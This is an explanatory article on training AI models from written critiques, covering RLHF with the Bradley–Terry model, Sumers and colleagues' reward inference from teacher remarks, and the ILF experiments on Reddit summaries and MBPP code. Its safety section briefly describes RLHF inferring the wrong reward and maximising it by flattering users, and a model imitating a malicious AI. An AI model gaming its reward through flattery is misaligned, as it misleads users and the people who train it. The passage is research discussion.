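# Learning from language feedback: training AI models on written critiques

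## Comparisons, critiques, and inferring rewards from a teacher's remarks

Learning from language feedback is a family of methods for training AI models on what people write about the models' outputs. A critique, also called language feedback, is a written remark that points out what is right or wrong with an output, or how to change it. Training on comparisons is more common. In a comparison, a person marks the better of two outputs without giving a reason. Critiques are harder to use because a training algorithm needs a number or a target text, and a critique is neither. Some researchers use critiques to infer what the teacher values. Others have a model revise its output using the critique, then train it to imitate the revision. More recent methods train a model to predict each word as it would after reading the critique.

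*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, gives the example of a short text which states that artificial intelligence could transform industries but that people need to handle the ethical concerns. A model summarises it as "AI can change industries", and the critique is "Misses the ethical concerns." To judge the same summary by comparison, a person needs a second one, such as "AI could reshape many industries, though ethical problems remain", and would rightly mark the second as better. But the second summary is also longer and more cautious in tone, and the preference alone doesn't show a model which of these differences decided it.

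### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the basic recipe: start from a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. A reward model is a network that gives any output a single score, r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952:

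P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The language model then becomes the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and training raises its expected reward. Developers also penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective as the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the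 starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/τ), where r is the output's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Any error in r therefore passes into the policy. If annotators preferred the second summary for its clause on ethics, but the reward model fitted their choice by scoring length, training will produce longer summaries. Lambert lists length bias as a known difficulty of RLHF. More comparisons can correct the error if they include short summaries that mention ethics and long ones that do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons have stayed in use partly because they are simple and suit probabilistic models of choice. A preference dataset may also contain ratings or critiques.

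### How much a judgement can carry

A critique can carry more information than a comparison. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) make this point about training robots in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. Many comparisons carry less. When one output already has a 90% chance of winning, the person's choice carries about half a bit on average. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) also cite the limited information in comparisons as the reason for their method, which trains a model to imitate revised outputs. The writer of a critique can choose from a vast number of sentences and say what is wrong and where.

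Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) expressed this intuition mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In one of their examples, a learner has to find a hidden chain of L correct reasoning steps, with S candidates for each step. They measure difficulty by the longest possible series of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on the earlier ones. If the learner is told only whether the whole chain is right, this length grows as S^L. If it is told which step is the first wrong one, the length grows as S × L. If it is also told the correction for that step, the length grows as L, and if it is shown the full answer, the length is constant. With ten candidates and five steps, the first three figures are 100,000, 50 and 5, ignoring constant factors.

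That calculation starts from a bare right-or-wrong signal and doesn't include a comparison between two chains. Someone who compares two wrong chains and prefers the one with more correct steps gives the learner information that a right-or-wrong signal would not. So the result shows directly that critiques can beat bare scores, but it applies to comparisons only through the one-bit limit.

A learner may also miss some of the information in a sentence. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, describe a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25 and hears "you forgot to carry over the tens term". A pupil who has never heard of carrying learns only that the answer is wrong, which a cross in the margin would also have conveyed. Xu and colleagues' theory assumes that the learner can check whether a hypothesis about the task is consistent with the feedback.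 Ordinary speech makes that check difficult. *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots, treats natural language as too ambiguous to be a reliable signal of human intent by itself. The success of a method for learning from critiques therefore depends on how it turns words into a training target.

### Remarks as evidence about a reward function

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat each remark as evidence about what the teacher values. Their learner is a small agent in a game, far simpler than a language model. The teacher has a reward function that the learner cannot see:

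R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present when the learner takes action a in state s, and w holds the worth of each feature to the teacher. The learner has to estimate w. It splits every remark into a sentiment ζ, a single number for how positive or negative the words are, and a vector of target features f, which records what the remark is about. The two connect through one assumption:

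ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

In words, the teacher's sentiment equals the worth of the things being discussed, plus random noise. This makes the problem a linear regression, in which the learner looks for the weights that best explain how pleased or displeased the teacher sounded.

Filling in f is the hard part. Sumers and colleagues drew on research into how human teachers give feedback to distinguish three kinds of remark, each with its own rule. The examples below come from their game, in which a learner steers a robot around a board to collect coloured shapes.

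| Kind of remark | Example | Sentiment ζ | How the learner sets f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | Counts the features in what the learner has just done |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | Counts the features in the action that the learner should have taken |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | +13 | Marks the features that the teacher names |

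The learner scales f so that its entries add up to one, which gives all remarks the same weight.

A constructed example with the paper's settings shows how much one positive remark can change the learner's estimates. Every weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which gives it about a 95% probability of lying between −10 and 10. The noise variance is 0.5. Suppose the teacher writes "Blue squares are valuable", with a sentiment of +13. Then f is 1 for blue squares and 0 for everything else, and the new estimate for blue squares is 13 × 25 / (25 + 0.5), or about 12.7. The variance of that weight drops from 25 to about 0.5, so the remark removes most of the uncertainty about it.

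Now suppose instead that the learner has collected two pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher replies with praise worth +17. The entries of f are 2/3 for pink squares and 1/3 for blue circles. Each weight moves by

17 × 25f / (25 × (4/9 + 1/9) + 0.5)

where f stands for that object's own entry. Pink squares come out at about 19.7 and blue circles at about 9.8. The two-to-one split reflects how many of each object the learner happened to pick up and has nothing to do with the teacher's taste. Weights of 17 for both objects would explain the praise perfectly, and so would 25.5 for pink squares and nothing at all for blue circles. The variance for blue circles falls only from 25 to about 20. Praise leaves open which object earned it, much as the comparison of the two summaries left open which difference had decided the vote.

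### Teaching people and teaching programs

Sumers and colleagues studied how people teach when nobody tells them what form their feedback should take. They recruited 208 people online and put them in pairs, and each pair played ten levels of a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per level to collect objects, enough time to reach one corner of the board. The other, the teacher, saw what every object was worth, from −10 to 10, and could then send chat messages for as long as they liked. An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined by how much.

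Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of the episodes, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%; some episodes had more than one kind. Teachers usually began by describing which objects were good, then moved on to plain praise as the learner improved. When scores dipped on the sixth level, they went back to describing. Imperative remarks were probably rare because spelling out the best route takes more effort than naming a good colour. Evaluative remarks, the most common kind, leave the learner the most to infer, but they often followed a description that had already given most of the information.

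Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners. The literal learner applies the model above unchanged. It uses a classifier trained on 685 labelled remarks to sort each remark into one of the three kinds, word lists to match terms such as "magenta" to features, and a sentiment tool made for social media to supply ζ.

The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. The first is that speakers are brief, so a remark with no detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", probably means that pink circles are good, and the learner gives it a sentiment of +15. The second is that speakers mention only what is relevant, so after each update the learner makes another update, with a sentiment of −30, for all the features the teacher did not mention.

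The last learner is a small neural network that predicts the weights directly from the teacher's words and the learner's behaviour. Sumers and colleagues trained it on the games between humans, without giving it rules for different kinds of remark.

They recruited another 148 people to teach these programs live, and also ran the programs on recorded remarks from the human games. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

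| Learner | Recorded remarks | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points across live and recorded games combined, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 12.9. Live teaching gave no clear advantage overall, but its benefit grew over successive levels, as we would expect if teachers adapt their remarks to what the learner has just done.

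The pragmatic learner came close to the human score, but that score is an imperfect benchmark. Human learners saw their score after each level, which gave them information about the rewards that the programs never got. However, Sumers and colleagues also included pairs in which the learner ignored the teacher or the teacher misunderstood the task, which probably lowered the human score.

Another test gave the learners one kind of remark at a time, drawn from the whole collection, and scored them on 100 new levels. The pragmatic learner averaged 58.2 with descriptive remarks, 50.4 with evaluative ones and 31.7 with imperative ones. An evaluative remark is close to a bare score, so the better result with descriptive remarks fits the information argument. But the literal learner scored only 40.6 with descriptive remarks. Much of their value therefore depended on the learner's ability to interpret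 them using the two extra assumptions about what teachers mean.

### Limits, and later versions

The method worked under favourable conditions. Sumers and colleagues fixed the features and word lists by hand and chose shapes and colours that people find easy to name. A teacher who cared about something outside those features, such as the order in which the robot collected the objects, could not have conveyed it.

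Reducing the teacher's attitude to one number causes a subtler problem, because the strength of someone's wording is a poor measure of an object's value. Suppose the teacher who praised the two pink squares and the blue circle then writes "The pink squares are high valued", scored at +13. Since 13 is below the current estimate of 19.7, the literal learner lowers its estimate for pink squares to about 13.5. To account for the earlier praise, it raises its estimate for blue circles from 9.8 to about 20.3, so it now ranks blue circles above pink squares because the teacher praised pink squares.

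The neural network needs no word lists, but it failed on descriptive remarks with negative sentiment, such as "I think Yellow is bad," which were rare in its training data. Failing on such plain criticism is a serious weakness in a system for learning from critiques.

Later work has loosened several of these restrictions. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) replaced hand-set rules about conversation with a model of how speakers choose their words, and tested it on flight booking. In *QuickLAP*, a system for robots and semi-autonomous cars, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a language model to interpret each remark together with the user's physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel. The model returns a shift and a confidence level for each feature, so a vague "Stay away!" changes the weights less than "Stay away from cones".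 The list of features is still fixed. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model adds, broadens or removes features in response to the user's corrections, while demonstrations set the weights. That system ignores words about degree, such as "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

None of the learners in the game trained on comparisons, so the experiments of Sumers and colleagues could not show whether language or comparisons teach more. Yang and colleagues did compare the two, on a robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Their method takes a remark such as "move farther from the stove" and constructs an imaginary improved movement. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula in two ways, which turns one remark into a batch of comparisons. The first assumes that the user prefers the improved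 movement to the original, as in an ordinary comparison. The second assumes that the user also prefers it to the movements that other remarks would have produced, since the user could have made those remarks but chose this one.

Ten people taught the robot both ways, with 20 queries for each method. They rated the language version 23.9% higher on average and spent 11.3% less time on each query, including typing, partly because they had to watch only one movement instead of two. The result favours critiques, but the sample is small and the subject matter narrow. The researchers had trained the system on sentences about the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon, and it could not handle remarks about objects missing from that training. Eight of the ten users called comparisons convenient, and six said the same of language.

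## Imitation learning from language feedback, tested on summaries

Researchers at New York University developed imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) between 2022 and 2024. ILF uses a language model to interpret critiques, so it does not need the fixed list of features that the learners built by Sumers and colleagues required. The researchers tested ILF mainly on summaries of Reddit posts. They also collected comparisons on the same posts, so their results are direct evidence on whether models learn more from critiques than from comparisons.

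### How one round works

Scheurer and colleagues describe a cycle that can repeat. The earlier example of the summary that left out ethics shows the steps:

1. The policy writes a first output, "AI can change industries".
2. A person writes a critique, "Misses the ethical concerns."
3. A refiner, which is a language model that reads the source text, the first output and the critique, writes several revised versions, or refinements. One might be "AI could transform industries, but people need to handle the ethical concerns", and another "AI raises ethical concerns".
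4. A selector scores the refinements and picks one.
5. Finetuning, which means further training on chosen examples, makes the policy more likely to write the chosen refinement when it sees only the source text.

The last step leaves the first output and the critique out of the prompt, so the policy has to learn to write the better summary without them. This means nobody needs to supply critiques after training.

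For summaries, the selector was a language model. The researchers showed it the first output, the critique and a refinement, and asked whether the refinement incorporated the feedback. The score R was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Because such models are sensitive to phrasing, the researchers averaged the score over five versions of the question.

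### Deriving the training objective

Let c be the source text and x a possible summary. The derivation starts from an ideal distribution in which better summaries are more probable:

p*(x | c) ∝ exp(β R(x, c))

Here R is the quality of the summary, and β controls how strongly the distribution favours quality. The aim is to find the policy π with the smallest KL divergence from this target, averaged over source texts:

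KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(x | c) log p*(x | c) − Σ p*(x | c) log π(x | c)

The first sum does not contain π, so training cannot change it. The remaining term, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised training.

Nobody can add up this term over every possible summary or draw samples from p*. Scheurer and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, drawing summaries from a distribution q that is easier to sample from and weighting each one to correct for the difference between q and p*.

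loss = − Σ q(x | c) · [p*(x | c) / q(x | c)] · log π(x | c)

The distribution q describes the revised outputs from the first three steps of the cycle, in which the policy writes a first output, a person criticises it and the refiner revises it. The critique affects q by guiding the revision. If it steers the refiner towards good summaries, a handful of samples will include some worth imitating.

The weights p*/q cause a difficulty. The researchers can draw refinements from q, but they cannot calculate how probable a given refinement was, since that would mean summing over every first output and every critique that might have led to it. They assume that q is constant, on the grounds that good critiques make all the refinements about equally good. As a description of a language model this is false, because its probabilities for two summaries can differ by many orders of magnitude. With q out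 of the way, the weight of each refinement depends only on its score:

wᵢ = exp(β Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β Rⱼ)

Finally, they let β grow without limit. Suppose three refinements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. At β = 1, their weights are about 38%, 34% and 28%. At β = 10, they are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%, and at β = 100 the best refinement has more than 99.99% of the weight. In the limit, the loss reduces to −log π(x_best | c), which is ordinary supervised finetuning on the best refinement for each source text.

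Letting β grow makes the assumption about q less damaging, because large enough differences in βR outweigh any fixed differences in q. But Scheurer and colleagues count it as an advantage of ILF over reinforcement learning that ILF aims at a varied set of good outputs. Letting β grow removes this advantage, because in the limit the target puts all its probability on the top-scoring summary.

Another substitution matters more in practice. R is supposed to measure a summary's quality, but the selector estimates whether the summary follows the critique. For example, the summary "AI raises ethical concerns" follows the critique but omits the text's main point.

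The researchers also derive ILF as a form of Bayesian inference, which combines a prior expectation with evidence. The best policy under RLHF already has this form, with the starting model's probabilities as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In ILF, the prior is what the refiner would write given the critique, and the evidence is the selector's score. Training alternates between using new critiques to improve the distribution that combines the two and finetuning the policy to match it. This derivation puts ILF and RLHF in one framework and gives a reason to run several rounds. It cannot show that critiques help, because it assumes that they are informative and that the refiner uses them.

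### A hundred critiques

The first test, reported in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), used only 100 Reddit posts. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, summarised the posts, and the researchers wrote the critiques themselves. InstructGPT then produced 20 refinements per post, and the selector chose the one closest in meaning to the critique, as measured by text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about). The researchers finetuned the original GPT-3 on the chosen refinements because OpenAI did not let customers finetune InstructGPT.

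The researchers measured success by win rate, the share of cases where evaluators prefer a method's output to a stated alternative, with ties counting as half. On 100 new posts, the alternative was the summary the Reddit user had written of their own post. ILF won 51.0% of the time, with a standard error of 5.0 points. Finetuning on InstructGPT's first outputs won 44.0%, InstructGPT itself 35.0% and GPT-3 19.0%.

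The evidence that ILF matches human writers after 100 critiques is thin. When evaluators compared ILF directly with finetuning on first outputs, ILF won 57.0% of the time, again with a standard error of 5.0, a lead that chance could easily produce. The evaluators had also designed the method and written the critiques.

### Five thousand critiques

For the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues selected 31 annotators through the company Surge AI. For each of 5,000 training posts, an annotator compared two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal summary. The critique had to address the most important shortcoming. Critiques averaged about 20 tokens (words or parts of words); 77% concerned missing information and 16% concerned factual accuracy. Collecting the data and evaluating the results cost $40,000.

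The ideal summaries are a higher standard than the one used in 2022, because evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time. The table gives win rates against human-written ideal summaries on 698 test posts. The results come from two separate evaluations, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.9 points.

| Method, with 5,000 training examples | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
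|---|---|---|
| ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Finetuning on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Finetuning on first outputs | 27.3% | – |
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| Best of 64, chosen by a comparison-trained reward model | – | 45.1% |
| ILF and best of 64 combined | – | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms finetuning on human summaries, but a tie is a safer reading. ILF led by 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second. Both evaluations used the same ILF summaries, yet their win rate rose by almost five points from the first to the second, which is more than the gap between the two methods.

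Even a tie is surprising, since the human summaries were much better than the refinements. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would have written anyway. Before any finetuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, which means the refinements were more predictable to the model. Some of ILF's success may therefore come from training on a model's prose rather than from the critiques.

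The 4.0-point advantage over finetuning on first outputs is a better guide to the value of revising, though it combines the effects of the critique, the revision and the selection. The researchers could have separated these effects by finetuning a model on refinements written without critiques, but they did not.

### Why the results changed

With only 100 critiques, ILF won 19.6% of comparisons with human summaries in the new study, down from 51.0% in 2022. The stronger human summaries explain much of the drop, but they cannot explain why ILF also lost its lead over the alternatives. Finetuning on 100 first outputs also won 19.6%, and the instruction-following model won 20.8% without any extra training.

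*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, lists several possible causes. The 2022 critiques had to mention how to improve the summary, so they often nearly dictated the answer. The hired annotators wrote more varied remarks. The prompts, training settings and evaluators also changed.

The quality of the refinements fits the explanation based on critiques. In 2022, adding a critique raised the refiner's win rate over first outputs from 50.3% to 60.5%. In 2023, the gain was less than half as large, from 59.4% to 63.9%. Selecting refinements by embedding similarity, which worked in 2022, also failed on the new critiques. The selected refinements beat randomly chosen ones only 48.3% of the time, perhaps because a remark such as "too vague" has little in common with the text of a good summary.

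### Critiques against comparisons

To test learning from comparisons, Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on the annotators' 5,000 choices. The instruction-following GPT-3 then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the reward model picked the best. The researchers used this method, called best-of-64 sampling, as a simpler stand-in for RLHF. Its summaries won 45.1% of the time, nine percentage points more than ILF's in the same evaluation.

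Best-of-64 sampling generates and scores 64 summaries for each one it returns, while the ILF model generates only one. A developer could avoid this extra computation by finetuning a model on the highest-scoring summaries. That would also make the comparison with ILF fairer, but the study did not include such a model.

However, critiques took annotators longer, at about 183 seconds each compared with 62 for a comparison. In the time needed for 5,000 critiques, they could have made almost 15,000 comparisons. More comparisons would probably have helped, since the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices rose from 67.2% with 1,000 examples to 73.4% with 5,000. Language was quicker than comparisons with Yang and colleagues' robot, where users had to watch movements, but two short summaries are quick to read.

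The best result came when the ILF model wrote the 64 summaries and the reward model chose among them. This combination of critiques and comparisons had a win rate of 50.8%, level with the human writers. Scheurer and colleagues infer that models learn different things about human preferences from the two. That is plausible, but the two best-of-64 systems also started from different models. Finetuning GPT-3 on first outputs, without critiques, had already put it 4.8 points ahead of the instruction-following model. Without a best-of-64 result for that finetuned model, it is unclear how much of the combination's 5.7-point gain came from the critiques.

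In a 2023 forum post, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, the researchers concede that ILF cannot simply replace RLHF. A reward model can keep scoring new outputs after annotation ends, but ILF needs a new critique for every output it revises. They also acknowledge that their papers do not demonstrate the greater sample efficiency, meaning more learning from each human judgement, that the information argument for critiques predicts.

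### What the critique adds

The researchers also evaluated the refinements before any finetuning. Evaluators compared each refinement with the first output, and crowd workers checked whether the refinement addressed the most important point in the critique.

| Version of the summary | Win rate over first output | Deals with the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Refined without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
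| Refined with the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refined with the critique, best of five selected | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The largest gain, 9.4 points over an even split, came from asking the model to improve its summary without any human feedback. Adding the critique gained another 4.5 points, and selection added 5.2 more. The critique's full share is probably somewhat larger than 4.5 points, because selection also uses the critique.

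The right-hand column is better evidence that the refiner uses the critique. Including the critique raised the share of summaries that fixed the main problem by almost 19 percentage points. About half of the summaries still didn't fix it, which means much of the information that annotators put into their critiques never reached the training data.

The selector also lost information. Its choices beat random ones 56.0% of the time, while always choosing the longest refinement beat them 65.0% of the time. Length worked well here because most critiques were about missing information and the first outputs were short, averaging 29 tokens against 41 for the human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues consider length a task-specific rule of thumb and recommend the model-based selector, which they say performs well. But the reward model trained on comparisons beat random choices 63.3% of the time, so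 comparisons worked better than the critique-based question even for choosing among refinements. Later research tries to do without such scores. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that mapping mixed remarks to single numbers can be unclear or arbitrary.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the policy to write a critique of a first output and then the refinement. This policy had a win rate of 26.1% against human summaries, ten points below the policy trained on refinements alone. The researchers suspect that learning both tasks was too hard for the model or required more data than they had.

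### Repeating the cycle

ILF is meant to run for several rounds, with people critiquing the newly trained policy's outputs each time. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on 100 refinements, collected critiques of the new model's summaries, and finetuned it again on the resulting 100 refinements. This model beat one given a second batch of 100 first-round refinements instead, with a win rate of 53.2% and a standard error of 1.9.

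The advantage disappeared against a stronger alternative, GPT-3 trained in one go on an equal number of first-round refinements. Summaries from the repeated cycle won 49.4% of comparisons after two rounds and 50.9% after three. A fresh GPT-3 trained on the pooled refinements from all three rounds did better, at 55.6%, but one trained on those from two rounds won only 48.9%. Chen and colleagues suggest that later rounds produce better training data, but that finetuning the same model repeatedly makes it forget what it learned earlier. The trial is inconclusive because it used only 100 refinements per round and the results were uneven.

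### The case for safety

In the forum post, the researchers argue that ILF could be safer than RLHF. A comparison doesn't include the reason for a preference, so RLHF may infer the wrong reward and then maximise it by whatever means work, which may include flattering the user. A critique can guide the policy's exploration by specifying the change people want. The researchers call this process-based supervision because critiques can address each step of a task and the refinements determine what the policy learns at each step of training.

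That is a loose use of the term. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* quotes a stricter definition by Stuhlmüller and Byun, in which people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. The annotators in the summary experiments saw only finished summaries, so their feedback, though more detailed than a comparison, still judged outcomes. The experiments therefore do not test the benefits of supervising a process.

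ILF still optimises against an imperfect score. One commenter on the post notes that optimising too hard for reward in RLHF produces nonsense, and asks whether the same happens with "best incorporates the feedback". The published results don't answer this, because selecting the best of five refinements is only weak optimisation. The commenter also expects that current models could write the critiques themselves, and worries that a paper on producing accurate code advances a capability with dangerous uses.

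Supervised finetuning trains a model to predict text, and the post also notes that some researchers fear a model predicting what an AI would write could end up predicting a malicious AI. ILF carries this risk because AI models write its training targets. The post suggests asking for refinements that look human-written and selecting the ones that do. It accepts that ILF, like RLHF, fails where people cannot judge the outputs well enough to criticise them.

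Much of the case depends on whether supervised finetuning is safer than reinforcement learning, which the post describes as a long-running debate. One measurement in the 2023 study gives some reason for caution. Scheurer and colleagues used KL divergence, measured in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), to estimate how far finetuning had moved GPT-3 from its original distribution. ILF moved it by 1.10 nats, finetuning on first outputs by 0.83, and finetuning on human summaries by 0.55. They had expected refinements to change the model less than human summaries, because the refinements were written by a model.

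Earlier research found that models optimised on comparisons are more likely to develop undesirable behaviour the further they move from their starting point. Nobody has shown that this applies to ILF, but its loss does not penalise such movement, unlike RLHF. For best-of-64 sampling, a standard formula gives a divergence of 3.17 nats, measured from a different starting model. ILF may therefore change a model less than methods based on comparisons, but the study did not measure a model trained with RLHF.

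## Code generation, and whether models use the critiques they get

The language model that selected refinements in the summary experiments was weak at judging their quality. Programs can be checked more dependably with unit tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) therefore applied ILF to programming and used unit tests to select refinements.

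### One bug and its repair

The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 beginners' exercises. Each has a description, a model solution and three unit tests, one of which the researchers included in the description. One exercise asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and this faulty program adds up the three lowest numbers of any kind:

```
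def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The test in the description uses the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, for which the correct answer is 37. The faulty program passes this test because every number in the list is positive. But for the list −5, 0, 3, 4, 10, it returns −2 instead of 17.

A failed test shows only that something is wrong. The human critique points out that the program ignores the word "positive" and adds that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0". The repair is one extra line before the sorting step:

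```
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

### From failed programs to training data

The policy was CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters for writing Python. It wrote 30 programs for each exercise, and on 321 exercises none of them passed. For each of these exercises, annotators looked at up to ten failed programs and chose one that seemed easy to fix. They were instructed to write one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it, without whole lines of code (the instructions are printed in the journal version by Chen and colleagues). They then repaired the program themselves with as few edits as possible.

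The researchers kept a sample only if the repair passed the tests, the critique was correct and the edit was small. That left 195 samples. Writing the critique and the repair took 27 minutes and cost $23 per sample on average.

The researchers trained two copies of CodeGen. The first, the refiner, learned from 44 samples to reproduce a human's repair of a faulty program, given the program and a critique. It then received human critiques for 128 other exercises and wrote 30 refinements for each exercise. About 19% of these refinements passed the tests, and 78 exercises had at least one that passed. For each of the 78, the researchers picked a passing refinement at random and trained the second copy to write it from the exercise description alone.

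In ILF's terms, the reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. But three tests can miss a bug, and a refinement can pass them without following the critique.

### Results on 100 exercises

The researchers tested the final model on 100 other exercises and measured pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. If c out of n sampled programs pass, the estimate for one exercise is

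pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing program. If 3 of 30 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 72%.

The table includes two extra refiners from the journal version. In every row, the model tested is CodeGen.

| CodeGen finetuned on | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
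| Human critiques, refinements by finetuned CodeGen | 36% | 68% |
| Human critiques, refinements by GPT-3.5 | 34% | 68% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Human critiques, refinements by GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |
| Nothing (no further training) | 26% | 59% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and refinements, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and refinements, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |

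The test used only 100 exercises, so ILF's three-point lead over human repairs could easily be chance. A pass rate of 36% could have a standard error of almost five points, and untrained CodeGen scored 31% on the whole of MBPP but 26% on these 100. The overall pattern is more convincing, because all four models trained on human critiques or repairs scored between 32% and 36%, and none of the others scored above 26%.

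The low score for MBPP's own solutions is surprising, since those programs are correct. Chen and colleagues explain it as they did in the summary experiments: refinements are closer to what the model already writes. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and found more programs with a perplexity above 100 among MBPP's solutions than among the refinements or human repairs. But if this explanation is right, the advantage of refinements need not come from the critiques. Human repairs are also small edits of CodeGen's own programs, and they beat MBPP's solutions by 11 points.

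The comparison with human repairs also leaves out some of the human work behind ILF. Both models trained on 78 programs, but to get its 78, ILF needed 44 human repairs to train the refiner and critiques on 128 other exercises, including 50 where every refinement failed. Annotators had also written repairs for those 128 exercises, so a model could have trained on repairs for all 128. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an hour spent writing critiques improves a model more than an hour spent writing repairs.

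The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refiners remove most of the need for human repairs. They needed only two worked examples in the prompt, instead of 44 for training, and the final models scored within four points of the original. A developer could then pay only for critiques, which should cost less than the full $23, though the study did not time critique writing separately.

### Testing whether the critique matters

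A refiner might repair a program without using the critique. To check, Chen and colleagues tested CodeGen before any finetuning, giving it either the right critique for each program or one written for a different program. Pass@10 was 13.8% with the right critiques and 4.0% with the unrelated ones. The content of the critique clearly mattered, but the gap may be larger than the benefit of a relevant critique, since an irrelevant one can mislead a model. A version with no critique would have been a better baseline.

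The finetuned refiner also succeeded less often when a critique covered more bugs. This may mean that the model has trouble using long critiques, and Chen and colleagues propose giving it the critique one step at a time. However, programs with more bugs are also harder to repair, whatever the critique looks like.

Scheurer and colleagues ran a simpler test in 2022. They generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked models to remove up to three of them without changing anything else. For example, a model had to delete "jerk" from a sentence that called someone a jerk, a nice person and an idiot. Only an exact match with the target sentence counted. The 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT succeeded 38.5% and 35.6% of the time, and no smaller version exceeded 9%. When Scheurer and colleagues repeated the test in 2023, the largest models scored 38.5% and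 35.8%, and the smaller ones scored 8.2% or less.

The researchers concluded that only large models can use feedback, so they chose a large model to refine summaries. The programming results weaken that conclusion by suggesting that a small model can learn to use critiques of a particular kind. CodeGen is about the size of the models that failed the word-removal test, and only 2.0% of its refinements passed before training. After training on 44 examples, 19% passed.

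### Stronger models and better critiques

Much stronger models also fail to make full use of critiques. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, set up conditions that should have made it easy:

1. A solver model answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini writes a critique with the correct answer in front of it, and for some tasks the full solution too.
3. A filter masks the correct answer if it appears in the critique.
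4. The solver tries again, with all its earlier answers and their critiques in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

The solvers were three Llama models from Meta and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication.

With the critiques, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. These results fit Xu and colleagues' theory that explanations help more than verdicts alone, but the study didn't test comparisons as a form of feedback.

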